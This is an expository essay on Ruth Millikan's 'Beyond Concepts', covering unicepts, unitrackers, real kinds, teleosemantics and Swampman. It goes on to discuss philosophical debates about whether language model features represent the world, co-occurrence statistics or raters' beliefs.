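# Ruth Millikan's "Beyond Concepts": unicepts, unitrackers and what language model features are about

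## The book's starting point: a world of real kinds and words without definitions

*Beyond Concepts: Unicepts, Language, and Natural Information* (Oxford University Press, 2017), by Ruth Garrett Millikan, a philosopher of mind, language and biology at the University of Connecticut, offers a theory of how people and other animals think about things in the world. Philosophers have usually explained this through shared concepts. On that view, two English speakers both have the concept of a dog, and something like a definition inside that concept settles which things are dogs. Millikan replaces the shared concept with two items private to each thinker, a "unitracker" for recognising a thing when it turns up again and a "unicept" that links whatever the thinker has stored about it.

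*Beyond Concepts* (2017) builds on two of Millikan's earlier books. *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, which her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) dates to 1984, tied meaning to biological function, and *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) dealt with thoughts about individuals, stuffs and kinds. In *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'* (2025), the philosopher Nick Shea reads the 2017 book as bringing these two lines of work together.

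In *Beyond Concepts*, Millikan takes up Kant's question of how knowledge is possible, but she approaches it as a naturalist. In a 2018 blog post of the same name, she takes for granted that people are evolved animals and that the world is roughly as natural science describes it. She therefore starts with the world and turns to the mind later, reversing Kant's order. Akagi (2019) remarks in a review that the book sets out a system more than it argues for a few central claims. Much of the support for the first chapter's picture of the world comes later, from what that picture helps to explain.

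### The clumpy world

The book starts with a thought experiment, which Dorit Bar-On describes in *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, a set of reading notes that Millikan lightly edited. The thought experiment involves a graph with one dimension for every respect in which things can vary, such as weight, hardness or furriness. Every ordinary physical object that exists at a given moment is a dot, positioned according to its properties. Almost the whole graph is empty, because most combinations of properties belong to nothing. For example, no object is as big as a cathedral and as furry as a rabbit. The dots sit in clumps, close to one another along many dimensions at once. Rabbits, Gothic cathedrals and compact discs each form a clump.

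Some of the emptiness exists because things that last, or that produce more things like themselves, use up material and room, so other possible things never get made.

A clump counts as a real kind when its members resemble one another for a common reason. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the term "real kind" back to John Stuart Mill and notes that, unlike "natural kind", it doesn't suggest that only the natural sciences deal with such kinds. Jade is not a real kind, because the name covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which look and behave much alike but for separate reasons. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999), Millikan points out that someone who studies nephrite and draws conclusions about jadeite may well be right, but only by luck. Red triangular things provide even less basis for such conclusions. In *Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014), an account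 of the same ideas for psychologists that still uses the word "concept", she observes that finding one red triangle to be sweet tells us nothing about the taste of the next.

Real kinds make induction, the step from examined cases to unexamined ones, work. A chemist needs only one pure sample of diethyl ether to measure the compound's boiling point. She might repeat the experiment in case she misread the thermometer, but another pure sample would boil at the same temperature. She also knew beforehand that ether would have a single boiling point, because chemical compounds in general do. The book calls larger groups of kinds, such as chemical compounds, real categories. A person or animal that has learned how a category works knows what to find out about a new member.

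What holds a kind together varies from kind to kind. In what Millikan calls a historical kind, causal links among the members make them alike. No gene or property is common to all dogs, but dogs resemble one another because they share ancestors and because a gene that altered the animal drastically would seldom combine with the rest into a dog that survives. Chairs are a looser case. They resemble one another because carpenters and designers copy earlier chairs that suited human bodies, and human bodies are similar. Millikan's most elaborate example is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Similar machines and workers built all Valiants of that year from the same plans and materials, so an owner could predict that the fenders of a car left outdoors would rust well before the body did. Such predictions are only probable, because a member of a kind can lack a typical trait, as Manx cats lack tails.

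Eternal kinds, such as water or electrons, do not depend on history. Every member has the same inner structure, which by natural law produces the same observable properties at any place and time. Generalisations about eternal kinds therefore hold for every member.

Millikan groups individuals with both. A person who is tall, brown-haired and good at the piano today will probably be all of these tomorrow, and the inference from today's person to tomorrow's succeeds for much the same reason as the inference from one dog to the next. The person stays similar through ordinary physical persistence, whereas dogs resemble one another because of copying. One can think of an individual as a clump whose dots are the stages of a single life. This comparison matters later because Millikan models the names of kinds on the names of people.

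Millikan applies the notion of a real kind broadly. In the 1999 paper she includes Romanesque churches and, very roughly, Californians, and describes a long continuum from kinds that can support a science to kinds that support a few loose expectations. In *Reply to Nick Shea* (2025), she writes that a musical genre is also a real kind, since composers learn from one another and some musical elements belong together. But if being a real kind comes in degrees, the line between a real kind and a mere class gets faint at the lower end, and it may be hard to say which of the two a given word names. She treats colours as properties, not real kinds. According to Bar-On's notes, the book ties the names of properties to other sorts of anchor points, such as perfect circularity or, for basic colour words, the human perceptual system.

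### Names without definitions

If the world already comes in clumps, a word can attach to a clump without a definition. In *Thoughts of Real Kinds*, Millikan rejects the older view that "bird" is shorthand for a list of properties, or for sufficient likeness to typical birds. On that view, understanding the word means having the list in mind, and two people mean the same thing by it if their lists agree.

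Her alternative is direct reference, in which a name stands for a thing without relying on a description of it. The most familiar examples are the names of people. A child recognises its mother by her face, voice and smell, but none of these makes her the person she is, and a stranger with the same face would not be its mother. Millikan holds that words for kinds also refer directly. The word "dog" refers to the dog clump, and Fido is a dog if he is somewhere in it. A speaker needs only a fairly reliable way of recognising dogs, and many different ways will do. Children and chemists recognise sugar by different signs, and some people recognise red pines by the bark, others by the needles. All these methods can sometimes fail, and people can learn better ones without changing what they are thinking about.

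A kind can still have what Millikan calls a real definition, which is the explanation of why its members are alike. For water this would be its molecular structure, but people talked competently about water long before anyone knew that structure.

People can also think about a thing without being able to recognise the thing itself. Many people who have heard of molybdenum could not pick it out in a laboratory, yet they can wonder about it and ask questions. Millikan argues that recognising the word is already a way of recognising molybdenum, because other people's talk carries information about the metal much as light carries information about the surfaces it bounces off. She concedes that many readers find this unintuitive. The claim is important to her theory because without it, most of what anyone knows about distant or long-dead things would depend on descriptions after all.

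In a 2025 blog post, *Unicepts*, Millikan returned to the case against shared definitions with two arguments. First, children learn some 40,000 words in their first fourteen years, or about eight a day. If each word came with a definition, parents would have to pass on 40,000 definitions without explaining them or knowing how they did it. Second, she adds, philosophers who try to write the definitions down cannot agree on what "knowledge" and "freedom" mean, though they all supposedly learned this from their elders.

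This is a strong argument against definitions passed from one generation to the next. It is a weaker argument against the idea that children form similar pictures of dogs simply because they meet similar dogs. The second argument addresses that idea through the case of Helen Keller, whose experience was different because she was deaf and blind. She learned English as words spelled into her hand, later read and wrote it in braille, and in fluent prose mentioned clouds, the sound of a trumpet and the colour red. If understanding "cloud" requires the picture that sighted people have, then either Keller did not understand her own sentences or she was not writing English. Millikan finds neither believable and concludes that people can think of the same thing in quite different ways.

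Clouds seem to me the wrong place to press her, and red the right one.

Keller could feel rain and damp air, and others could tell her how these connect with clouds. But she knew about red almost entirely from other people's words. A defender of shared concepts can reply that she used the word "red" correctly while only partly grasping the concept. Millikan has to say that words alone were enough for Keller to have thoughts about red, so the example depends on the same claim about language as the molybdenum case.

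It is not entirely clear how much of the traditional notion of concepts Millikan means to discard. The review of *Beyond Concepts* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes the book's claim that "there are no such things as empirical concepts". In her reply to Shea eight years later, she writes that she does not deny that concepts exist, that people surely share many of them, and that they are not what she means by unicepts. Her position on definitions is the same in the book and the reply.

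### Functions and mistakes

Millikan uses functions to explain what makes a thought be about dogs, since no definition does. A device's proper functions are the effects that explain why it has lasted and why more like it keep appearing. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Natural selection, learning and culture can all preserve a device for its effects.

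The book's own example is the anhinga, a fish-eating bird that spreads its wings so that their shadow makes minnows easier to see. The wings did not evolve for this, but one of the bird's behaviours did evolve to exploit the shadow and cannot succeed without it. Millikan counts casting the shadow among the wings' proper functions because a cooperating device depends on it.

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain what a thought is about by the functions of the mechanisms that make or use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them in *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. On a purely causal theory, a thought is about whatever causes it, so if a fox at dusk causes someone to think "dog", the fox is part of what the thought is about, and the person has made no mistake. On a teleosemantic theory, taking the fox for a dog is an error, because the mechanism behind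 the thought has a function and can fail to perform it.

In this theory, a mechanism's function depends on how it came to be there, so anyone applying the theory to a machine has to start with how the machine came about.

### Language models and the question about them

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. During training, a program runs the network over an enormous body of text and keeps nudging the weights so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers then fine-tune the result, which means that they train it further on chosen examples or on scores for its answers, until it serves as an assistant. Inside the network, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which layer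 after layer of the network recalculates. These lists are the model's internal activity. One can treat each list as a point in a space of many dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that researchers interpret as standing for something, such as a city or an error in a computer program. To find features in large numbers, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that approximates the activity *x* as a sum:

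*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction, each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a fixed offset. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction in which nearly all the *f*s are zero. The autoencoder doesn't label the features, so researchers typically read the passages in which a feature is most active and decide what it seems to stand for.

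This slightly resembles Millikan's graph, with its dots in a space of many dimensions. But her dots are objects positioned by their own properties, while a model's points are pieces of text that training has arranged in whatever way helps predict more text. A feature that is active in passages about rabbits may be tracking rabbits, or only the ways people write about them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) addresses the more general question of whether the internal states of systems that learn from text alone can have any meaning of their own. A survey by Millière and a co-author (2026) still counts representation among the topics philosophers disagree about.

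Millikan's theory suggests a more specific question: does anything in a language model have the function of recognising one thing through varied signs and gathering information about it? She does not ask this herself, so comparing unitrackers with features extends her theory. None of the articles from 1979 to 2024 in her curriculum vitae has language models in its title, and her 2025 posts on unicepts do not mention them. Her 1999 paper on historical kinds does argue that human psychology and robot psychology would be separate sciences, because nothing would ground an inference from one to the other, provided that nobody copied the principles of the robots' design from humans. Language models learn from human writing, so it is not obvious whether they meet that condition.

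## How unitrackers and unicepts work, and where critics object

In a review of Millikan's book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Andrea Onofri gives the example of someone who sees a lion out of its cage and then hears from its roar that it is angry. The light reaching her eyes and the sound reaching her ears have nothing physically in common. To conclude that an angry lion is on the loose, she has to treat both as coming from the same animal.

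On Millikan's account, a unitracker picks out, from everything arriving at the senses, the signs that carry information about one target, here the lion, and passes that information to a single unicept. When the person sees the lion, the unitracker connects her lion unicept to her unicept for being out of a cage. When she hears it roar, the unitracker connects the same lion unicept to her unicept for anger. Because both facts are connected to one unicept, she can use them together and run. In the book's definitions, reproduced in Hodges' Model's *Millikan's Unicepts and Unitrackers* (2026), Millikan tentatively models a belief as a connection of this kind.

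Inference in general depends on this. *How We Make Our Ideas Clear* (Millikan 2014) gives the example of someone who thinks that Bill is older than Sam and that Sam is older than Tom, and concludes that Bill is older than Tom. The step works only if the thinker treats the two thoughts of Sam as thoughts of one person. The thinker recognises the sameness by using the two thoughts together, without needing a further judgement that they are of the same person. For Millikan, knowing what one is thinking about is the ability to recognise when one is thinking of it again.

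It is harder to say what sort of thing a unicept is. Onofri notes that the book describes it as a link on one page and as a faculty in a footnote, but mostly as a component of beliefs and other attitudes. Akagi's review of *Beyond Concepts* calls it a body of knowledge. In her 2025 post, Millikan compares it to a nest of electrical leads that can activate one another, and says that too little is known about the brain to guess how a unicept is built. In a unicept of a kind, these connections are probabilistic. A person's dog unicept may be strongly connected to barking, but she must be able to set that connection aside for a particular dog that never barks.

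### Tracking without collecting

Many mechanisms recognise the same thing again without supplying information to any unicept. The visual system detects edges, but nobody needs to gather facts about an edge because it matters only for finding the object it belongs to. Colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light, often works the same way. Bar-On cites the book's example of a person who identifies lemons partly by their colour without using a unicept for yellow.

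The same person could also learn something about yellow itself, perhaps that it fades in the sun. Her colour constancy would then be working as a unitracker. Whether a mechanism is a unitracker depends on how its result is used, so showing that it responds reliably to one thing is not enough.

Learning to read shows that the extra step can be difficult. To understand what people say, children must recognise the same speech sounds in different voices. Yet many struggle to identify those sounds consciously and match them to letters. On Millikan's account, they have long been able to track the sounds but haven't yet formed unicepts for them.

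### How a unicept gets its target

In *How Unicepts Get Their Referents* (2017), the fifth chapter of the book, Millikan holds that a unicept refers to whatever its unitracker has the function of tracking. The thinker's beliefs about the thing don't settle this, and neither does what she would say if asked to point it out. In her reply to Shea, Millikan imagines that Bing meets Tweedledee, Bang meets Tweedledee's double, Tweedledum, and both remember exactly the same things about the man they met. Bing's unicept is still about Tweedledee and Bang's about Tweedledum, because those are the men their information came from.

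Millikan argues that a general function can give rise to a specific one, so a mechanism can have the function of tracking a particular individual even if that individual played no part in natural selection. A chameleon, for example, has a mechanism for matching its skin to whatever it sits on. When it sits on a certain shade of brown, the mechanism acquires the function of producing that shade, even if no chameleon has ever sat on that shade before.

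Imprinting in ducklings works the same way. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees. Natural selection preserved this behaviour because the first moving thing was usually the duckling's mother, so the general function of imprinting is to set up a unitracker for the mother. If her name is Samantha, the new unitracker's function is to track Samantha. The duckling does not need to know what a mother is. At first it may have only one way of recognising her, but it can add others and still track the same duck.

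The mechanism can also go wrong at this first step, as when goslings imprinted on the boots of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. According to Bar-On's notes, Millikan treats their unitrackers as having had two targets from the start: the mother, which imprinting is for, and the boots, which triggered it.

Other mechanisms are less particular about what they pick up. Many animals recognise individuals by smell and can start a new unitracker for any individual they meet. Rewards can also determine what an animal tracks. A rat that enjoys sweet food will learn to recognise whatever leads to it. The sweetness stands in for calories, which the rat's body needs but cannot detect quickly.

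### Tuning by contradiction

People also think about things that bring no immediate reward, such as the melting point of gold. Millikan proposes that for such unicepts, thinkers test their different ways of recognising the same thing by comparing them.

Suppose a jeweller recognises gold by its colour and by its density, which she works out by weighing a piece in air and then in water. One ring has the right colour, but its density is far too low. It cannot both be gold and not be gold, so at least one of her methods has failed, or she has misread the scale. If this keeps happening with rings of that colour, she will rely on colour less. She will then track gold better, even though nobody told her which rings were gold.

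She could notice the conflict only because she took the low density as a sign of some other metal. Failing to find that a thing has a property is different from finding that it lacks it. Millikan points out that someone who holds an apple in the dark can judge neither that it is red nor that it isn't. To find a contradiction, a thinker needs unicepts for properties that exclude one another and some idea of which properties should stay the same. Two pieces of gold may differ in shape but should not differ in density, whereas a single frog changes shape whenever it moves. Millikan calls this background knowledge a template. Someone who knows that cats keep their markings for life can use the markings to recognise a particular cat.

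Agreement counts as evidence in the same way. Thermometers that work on different principles give the same reading in the same bath of water, which is a good reason to believe that temperature is a real property. Most people who buy a thermometer could not explain how it works, but Millikan thinks this does not make their grasp of temperature any less well founded. Her tests involve only a few unicepts at a time. On this she disagrees with W. V. Quine, who held that statements about the world can be tested against experience only as a body. If he were right, nobody could be sure of having a sound concept of gold before testing a whole theory of the world.

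The idea goes back to Millikan's 1984 book, where she called the mechanisms "consistency testers". Shea explains in *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts* that Millikan thought it safer to test concepts in thought than in action, where a confused concept could get someone killed. A failed action is also a poor guide to what went wrong, because every action relies on many beliefs.

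Testing also helps to determine what a unicept is about. The jeweller keeps the methods that agree with one another, and they agree because they all respond to the same metal. Their proper function is therefore to track that metal.

### When tracking goes wrong

A unitracker with a clear target can still make mistakes. Someone who takes a stranger for a friend, for example, forms a false belief about the friend. Millikan thinks the cause is usually an unfavorable environment and seldom a defect in the mechanism. Similarly, predators often fail to catch their prey, usually without being defective.

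Sometimes the unicept itself is faulty. Ancient astronomers had one unicept for Hesperus, the evening star, and another for Phosphorus, the morning star, and stored information about Venus under both. Millikan calls such unicepts redundant. Gottlob Frege had explained cases like this by giving each name a public "sense", a way of thinking about the object that is attached to the word. Millikan thinks the two private unicepts are enough to explain them. They also explain how a rational person who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same Roman can believe that Cicero was bald and Tully was not.

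A unicept is equivocal if it holds information about two things. Someone who meets Tweedledee one day and Tweedledum the next, and takes them for one man, has an equivocal unicept. So does someone who unknowingly moves to Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. His water unicept is at first about water and gradually comes to be about both liquids. Millikan sees no point in asking exactly when this happens. She regards such confusions as ordinary, and admits that she mixes up some of her students in every new class of freshmen.

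A child's unicept for Santa Claus is empty, as were scientists' unicepts for caloric, the fluid once thought to make things hot. An empty unicept can still affect what people do, because they use it to identify things and draw conclusions.

Each kind of failure tends to produce signs that a thinker can notice. If she has redundant unicepts, she will find that the two supposed things share more and more properties and never differ. If a unicept is equivocal, she will find contradictions whenever she compares what she learned in different settings. Shea imagines a fan who thinks that John Baker the sensitive, political songwriter and John Baker the loud, apolitical actor are the same person, and slowly realises that they are two people. The usual sign of an empty unicept is that the thinker has few different ways of applying it.

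This last sign needs careful handling, because agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent of one another. A child hears about Santa Claus from parents and films, finds presents under the tree and may meet him in a department store, but everyone involved is repeating or acting out the same story.

### Swampman

If the target of a unicept depends on its history, a creature without a history cannot think about anything. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy papers. Davidson held that it could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and that it had no thoughts at all. Millikan had reached the same conclusion about a similar double three years earlier, on the grounds that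 it would have no evolutionary history.

*On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) defends this against philosophers who think dispositions could replace history. They would say that Swampman can think about Davidson's wife because he is disposed to respond to her and to hardly anyone else. Millikan asks which situations should count. If only actual encounters do, Swampman may one day mistake her sister for Davidson's wife, and he will never encounter many of the things he thinks about. If possible encounters count too, he might have lived in Australia near a woman who looks just like her. He would also take mechanical rabbits for real ones.

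Which conditions are normal for a person's judgements depends on how that person learned to make them. Millikan has learned to tell beeches from elms at some distance, and a laboratory technician has learned to read instruments that she can't. Swampman has learned nothing, so he has no history of learning to determine which conditions are normal for him. This is a problem for the obvious response, which is to count only what he would do in normal conditions. The argument makes it harder to leave history out, but it doesn't prove that no suitable principle exists. Millikan concedes that putting the burden of proof on the other side is not the best way to argue.

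Many people find it obvious that Swampman would have thoughts. According to Bar-On, Millikan replies in the book that insisting he has thoughts because he is like us inside begs the question. We could predict a good deal about him from what we know of humans, but our success would be a wild coincidence. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, seeks a compromise in which Swampman's states come to have content, but only if they depend on structures that continue to exist for a reason that gives them a function. This keeps the link between content and function but drops the requirement of a long past. Millikan could not easily accept it, since she holds that reference requires an evolutionary history as well as a personal one.

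### Can two people share a unicept?

Millikan argues that people do not share unicepts, because each person's unicept gets its information through a unitracker that may be unlike anyone else's, and calls up equally personal associations. Onofri objects to the first reason, returning to the example of the person who sees a lion and then hears it roar. If she had formed separate beliefs from seeing and hearing it, she would have needed a further thought to join them, namely that the lion she saw was the lion she heard. She doesn't seem to have had any such thought. More plausibly, she formed one unicept when she saw the lion and added to it when she heard the roar. So a unicept can stay the same while the way of recognising its target changes, and Onofri suggests that two people who recognise lions in different ways might likewise have the same unicept.

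Millikan's 2025 reply to Shea contains an answer, although she was not responding to Onofri. She writes that two people can't share a unicept and "could only have identical unicepts". A unicept is a particular thing in one person's head, just as a heart is in one person's chest.

This protects the claim that nobody shares unicepts, but it somewhat weakens the argument against concepts. Those who believe in shared concepts can say that two people have something of the same type without claiming that they share a piece of brain. Unicepts might also be sorted into types, for example by what they are about, and Onofri's argument removes one reason for thinking that they could not be. It does not affect the other half of Millikan's argument, which is about personal associations.

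Millikan's own view of concepts is unclear. The book denies that there are empirical concepts, but her 2025 reply accepts shared concepts. Stressing the word "empirical" doesn't reconcile the two, because the reply's first example is the concept of a dog, which is clearly empirical. The post that Shea was commenting on explains why we should replace concepts, but in the reply Millikan writes that she certainly does not wish to replace them with unicepts. Perhaps she now accepts concepts as a loose way of talking about people who understand each other, and denies only that they explain how anyone thinks. Shea prefers to say that Millikan has given a new account of what concepts are. He adds that, by her own theory, she and her rivals are probably thinking about the same thing.

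### Does the testing happen, and is it enough?

Shea also asks in his commentary whether people have mechanisms that check for coherence. Millikan based the idea on everyday reflection, and Shea looks for experimental support in his paper on consistency testers. The best evidence comes from the psychologist Asher Koriat. When people answer the same question several times, they are more confident in the answers they give consistently, and their confidence follows consistency more closely than accuracy. This suggests that the mind monitors whether its judgements agree.

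Millikan's proposal goes further, because it requires a conflict to change how people apply their concepts afterwards. The jeweller must rely less on colour, not just lose some confidence about one ring. Shea found no experiment that had tested this directly. He suggests finding out which cues people use to make a judgement, giving them evidence that contradicts it, and checking whether they use the same cues the next time. Other research indicates that the brain produces graded signals of surprise in many situations, so the real mechanism may be broader than a check for contradictions. People also tolerate a surprising amount of inconsistency between judgements they make in different contexts. That fits Millikan's view that the check covers only what someone is thinking at the moment, but it also means that some confusions could last a long time.

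Shea also discusses an objection that Robert Rupert raised in 1999. Two judgements can be consistent only if they already mean something, but on Millikan's theory, testing them for consistency is part of what gives them meaning. Shea replies that the mechanism can be described without mentioning meaning, because it only needs to detect when the same inner sentence occurs twice, or occurs once with a negation and once without. This answers the charge that the mechanism is circular, but leaves open whether it could give thoughts definite meanings.

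Shea doubts that agreement between methods could always settle what a thought is about. The jeweller's methods agree about gold, but if she has only ever tested jewellery, they agree equally well about gold jewellery. Millikan can reply that the metal explains the agreement, since its colour and density go together because of what gold is, whether or not anyone has made it into a ring. This works because gold is a real kind. Shea's examples of a short-lived musical genre and a particular shade of colour are harder for Millikan. She replies that a genre is a real kind and that colours are properties. This may be enough for a genre with a long tradition, but it is less convincing for one that lasted a single summer. It also doesn't explain what would make a thought be about one shade of blue and not a slightly darker one. Her reply doesn't address whether the testing takes place.

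Templates could narrow down the target, since someone who knows that she is tracking a colour will not end up thinking about a fabric. But Shea warns that mechanisms for setting targets may bring back an element of the view Millikan rejects, on which people think about things by way of descriptions. The duckling example suggests a way around this, because the imprinting mechanism makes the duckling's mother the target even though the duckling has no description of a mother. To give the same answer for Shea's examples, Millikan would have to show that people have comparable mechanisms for musical genres and shades of blue.

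## Are a language model's internal states about the world or about text?

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a few weeks hardly anyone hears about it. Most people still write that the capital is Warsaw, and so does a language model trained before the move. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses this case to show that whether the model has made a mistake depends on its task. The model has failed if its task is to name capitals, but it has succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

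The same goes for whatever inside the model produces the answer, since a state can be wrong about Poland only if it is about Poland. On a teleosemantic theory, what a state is about depends on functions, and training is the obvious place to look for a language model's functions. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about what training selects for.

### Training for accuracy

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system given only text cannot learn what words refer to. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way of connecting the word with one.

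Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model's internal states, unlike the octopus's, can be about the world if they meet two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the people who wrote the training text lived among the things they wrote about, and that this left traces in the text. Even word order often follows the order of events, as in "veni, vidi, vici". The link between a coconut and the model is indirect, but people rely on indirect links too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that a model with only text as input cannot represent the world. Coelho Mollo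 and Millière acknowledge that a large difference remains, because a text-only model depends on people for all of its links to the world, while people depend on others for only some of theirs.

Fine-tuning is relevant to the second condition. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer. This network's scores then guide further training of the language model. Since the raters look for accuracy, among other things, a state that helps the model give true answers tends to survive training because of the information it carries. Success now depends on facts about the world, so "Warsaw" would become a mistake if Poland moved its capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not conclude that the model understands anything or has a mind.

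They argue more tentatively that text prediction alone is sometimes enough. Keeping track of the pieces helps a network predict legal moves in a board game such as Othello, and researchers have found that networks trained to do this encode the position in ways that affect their predictions. But the list of moves completely determines the position, so tracking the board may be the same as tracking a complicated pattern in the list. Poland, by contrast, could move its capital without any change to the existing text, so the board-game result is hard to extend to most of what language models write about.

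Because this account depends on history, it has a counterpart to Swampman. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. It would produce the same answers, but on their view its states would not be about anything. Even brief fine-tuning could begin to change that.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, when models get most of their abilities from earlier training on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, since simple animals have meaningful internal states and a system without such states could still produce impressive text. This seems right, because a short stage of training can introduce a new standard of success even if it adds little skill.

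Grindrod is interested in the words a model produces rather than its internal states. He uses Millikan's account of language to argue that these words can be meaningful because the model draws on a language that already exists. A word has its function because speakers have copied it from one another, so a copy can keep that function even if nothing inside the copier is about what the word refers to. A meaningful answer about Warsaw therefore doesn't prove that the model has an internal state about Warsaw.

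### Co-occurrence and the beliefs of raters

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's kind of theory to a simpler system and gets a different result. The system is an algorithm that produces word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a network. Mallory classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for those that describe something and direct behaviour at the same time. A honeybee's dance, for example, both shows where nectar is and sends other bees there. According to Mallory, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. The embedding of "Warsaw" would then be about how people use the word "Warsaw". However, Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the content of its features, and the algorithm has no fine-tuning stage, so the analysis does not settle what a chatbot's features are about.

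*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that after training on text, a full language model's activity and features represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words appear together. It also concludes that fine-tuning then redirects these representations towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings.

To see why someone might stop at beliefs, suppose the raters haven't heard about Kraków either. They will mark "Warsaw" as correct and "Kraków" as wrong, and training will make the model more likely to say "Warsaw". Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, describes a rater judging text by her own beliefs and the model receiving only a number. The rater has had contact with the world, but training only requires the model's output to satisfy her. A frog, by contrast, goes hungry when its own fly detector fails.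 Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that the people who supply the text and the ratings can easily distort the truth before it reaches the model.

Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote about them. But nothing in the model changes when a fire goes out, whereas a frog's fly detector turns off when the fly leaves. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon adapts to a place where going outside unprotected is fatal, but the model keeps recommending walks in the fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

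The Mars example shows that the model is out of date, but out-of-date states can still be about something. An astronaut who misses the news about Kraków has a false belief about Poland, and historians think about Julius Caesar although he is dead and their thoughts can't track what he does. If thinking about something required live coupling with it, much human thought would be ruled out too. Cojocariu can answer that the astronaut and the historians, unlike the model, learned to think through direct encounters with other things.

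The argument about raters is harder to answer, because the rating process can't correct a false belief that all the raters share. A model that repeats the belief will score better than one that gives the true answer. One reply compares fine-tuning to natural selection. Frogs snap at any small black moving thing, and as Williams explains, selection preserved this habit because such things were usually flies, so catching flies counts as success. Similarly, one could say that fine-tuning rewards answers that raters approve of, and that these answers are usually true. But frogs that mostly caught pellets would starve, and the habit would disappear, whereas the raters' shared error has to be corrected from outside the rating process, for example by customers who complain or developers who hire better raters.

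Some training does not depend on anyone's opinion of an answer. Developers also reward models for writing programs that pass automatic tests, and a faulty program can fail those tests even if a rater believes it is correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot systems that learn from images, language and movement together, in which training preserves some internal states because they help the robot succeed at physical tasks. The case for saying that internal states are about human beliefs rather than the world is therefore strongest for chatbot training that consists of text and ratings.

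*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can deal competently with the world, at least as far as understanding goes, without having states directed at the world, so its conclusion is less dismissive than it may sound.

### Present use and internal maps

Another option is to look for a model's functions in what people design, deploy or use it to do, instead of in its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes such functions and calls them "deployment functions". On this view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. The function of each part of the chatbot is whatever it does to help answer those questions.

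The engineers don't need to know that the part exists. Roman concrete lasted well in seawater because minerals in it formed plates that resisted cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but on this proposal the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that was how they helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. Similarly, a state that helps a chatbot give correct capitals can have the function of carrying information about capitals, and it misrepresents Poland if it leads the chatbot to answer "Warsaw" after the capital has moved.

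The proposal suits researchers who look inside models, because they usually want to know why a model fails at its current job. It would also give content to the accidental copy of a trained model as soon as someone used it. But suppose that a travel company uses a model to answer customers' questions, while a linguist uses an identical copy to study what people typically write. The same internal state would seem to be about Poland's capital in the company's copy and about what people write in the linguist's. That may be acceptable for tools, since a brick can be a doorstop in one house and part of a wall in another. But Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to find meaning that does not depend on how people interpret a model, and meaning that changes with the user's purpose is not much more independent.

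Williams keeps training history as the standard of success and looks for a different link to the world. On this account, a set of internal states can represent part of the world if the relations among the states match the relations among the things. More precisely, there must be a way of assigning a thing *m*(*x*) to each state *x* such that

if *x* stands in relation *R* to *y*, then *m*(*x*) stands in relation *S* to *m*(*y*).

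On a city map, *R* might be distance on paper and *S* distance on the ground. Researchers have found similar correspondences in language models, where words for similar colours tend to produce similar activity. But such correspondences are very easy to find. For example, the distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match those between asteroids in another galaxy.

Williams therefore counts a correspondence only if the system exploits it. Later processing must respond to the relation between the states, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the one in the world. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, agrees that relations between states represent relations between things only when some computation uses them. He suggests that a language model's attention heads, which compare the vectors for different pieces of text,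 use these relations.

There is some evidence that later processing responds to such relations. Williams cites an experiment in which a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a vector to its internal activity. When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the answer tended to become "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector can hardly be the whole mechanism.

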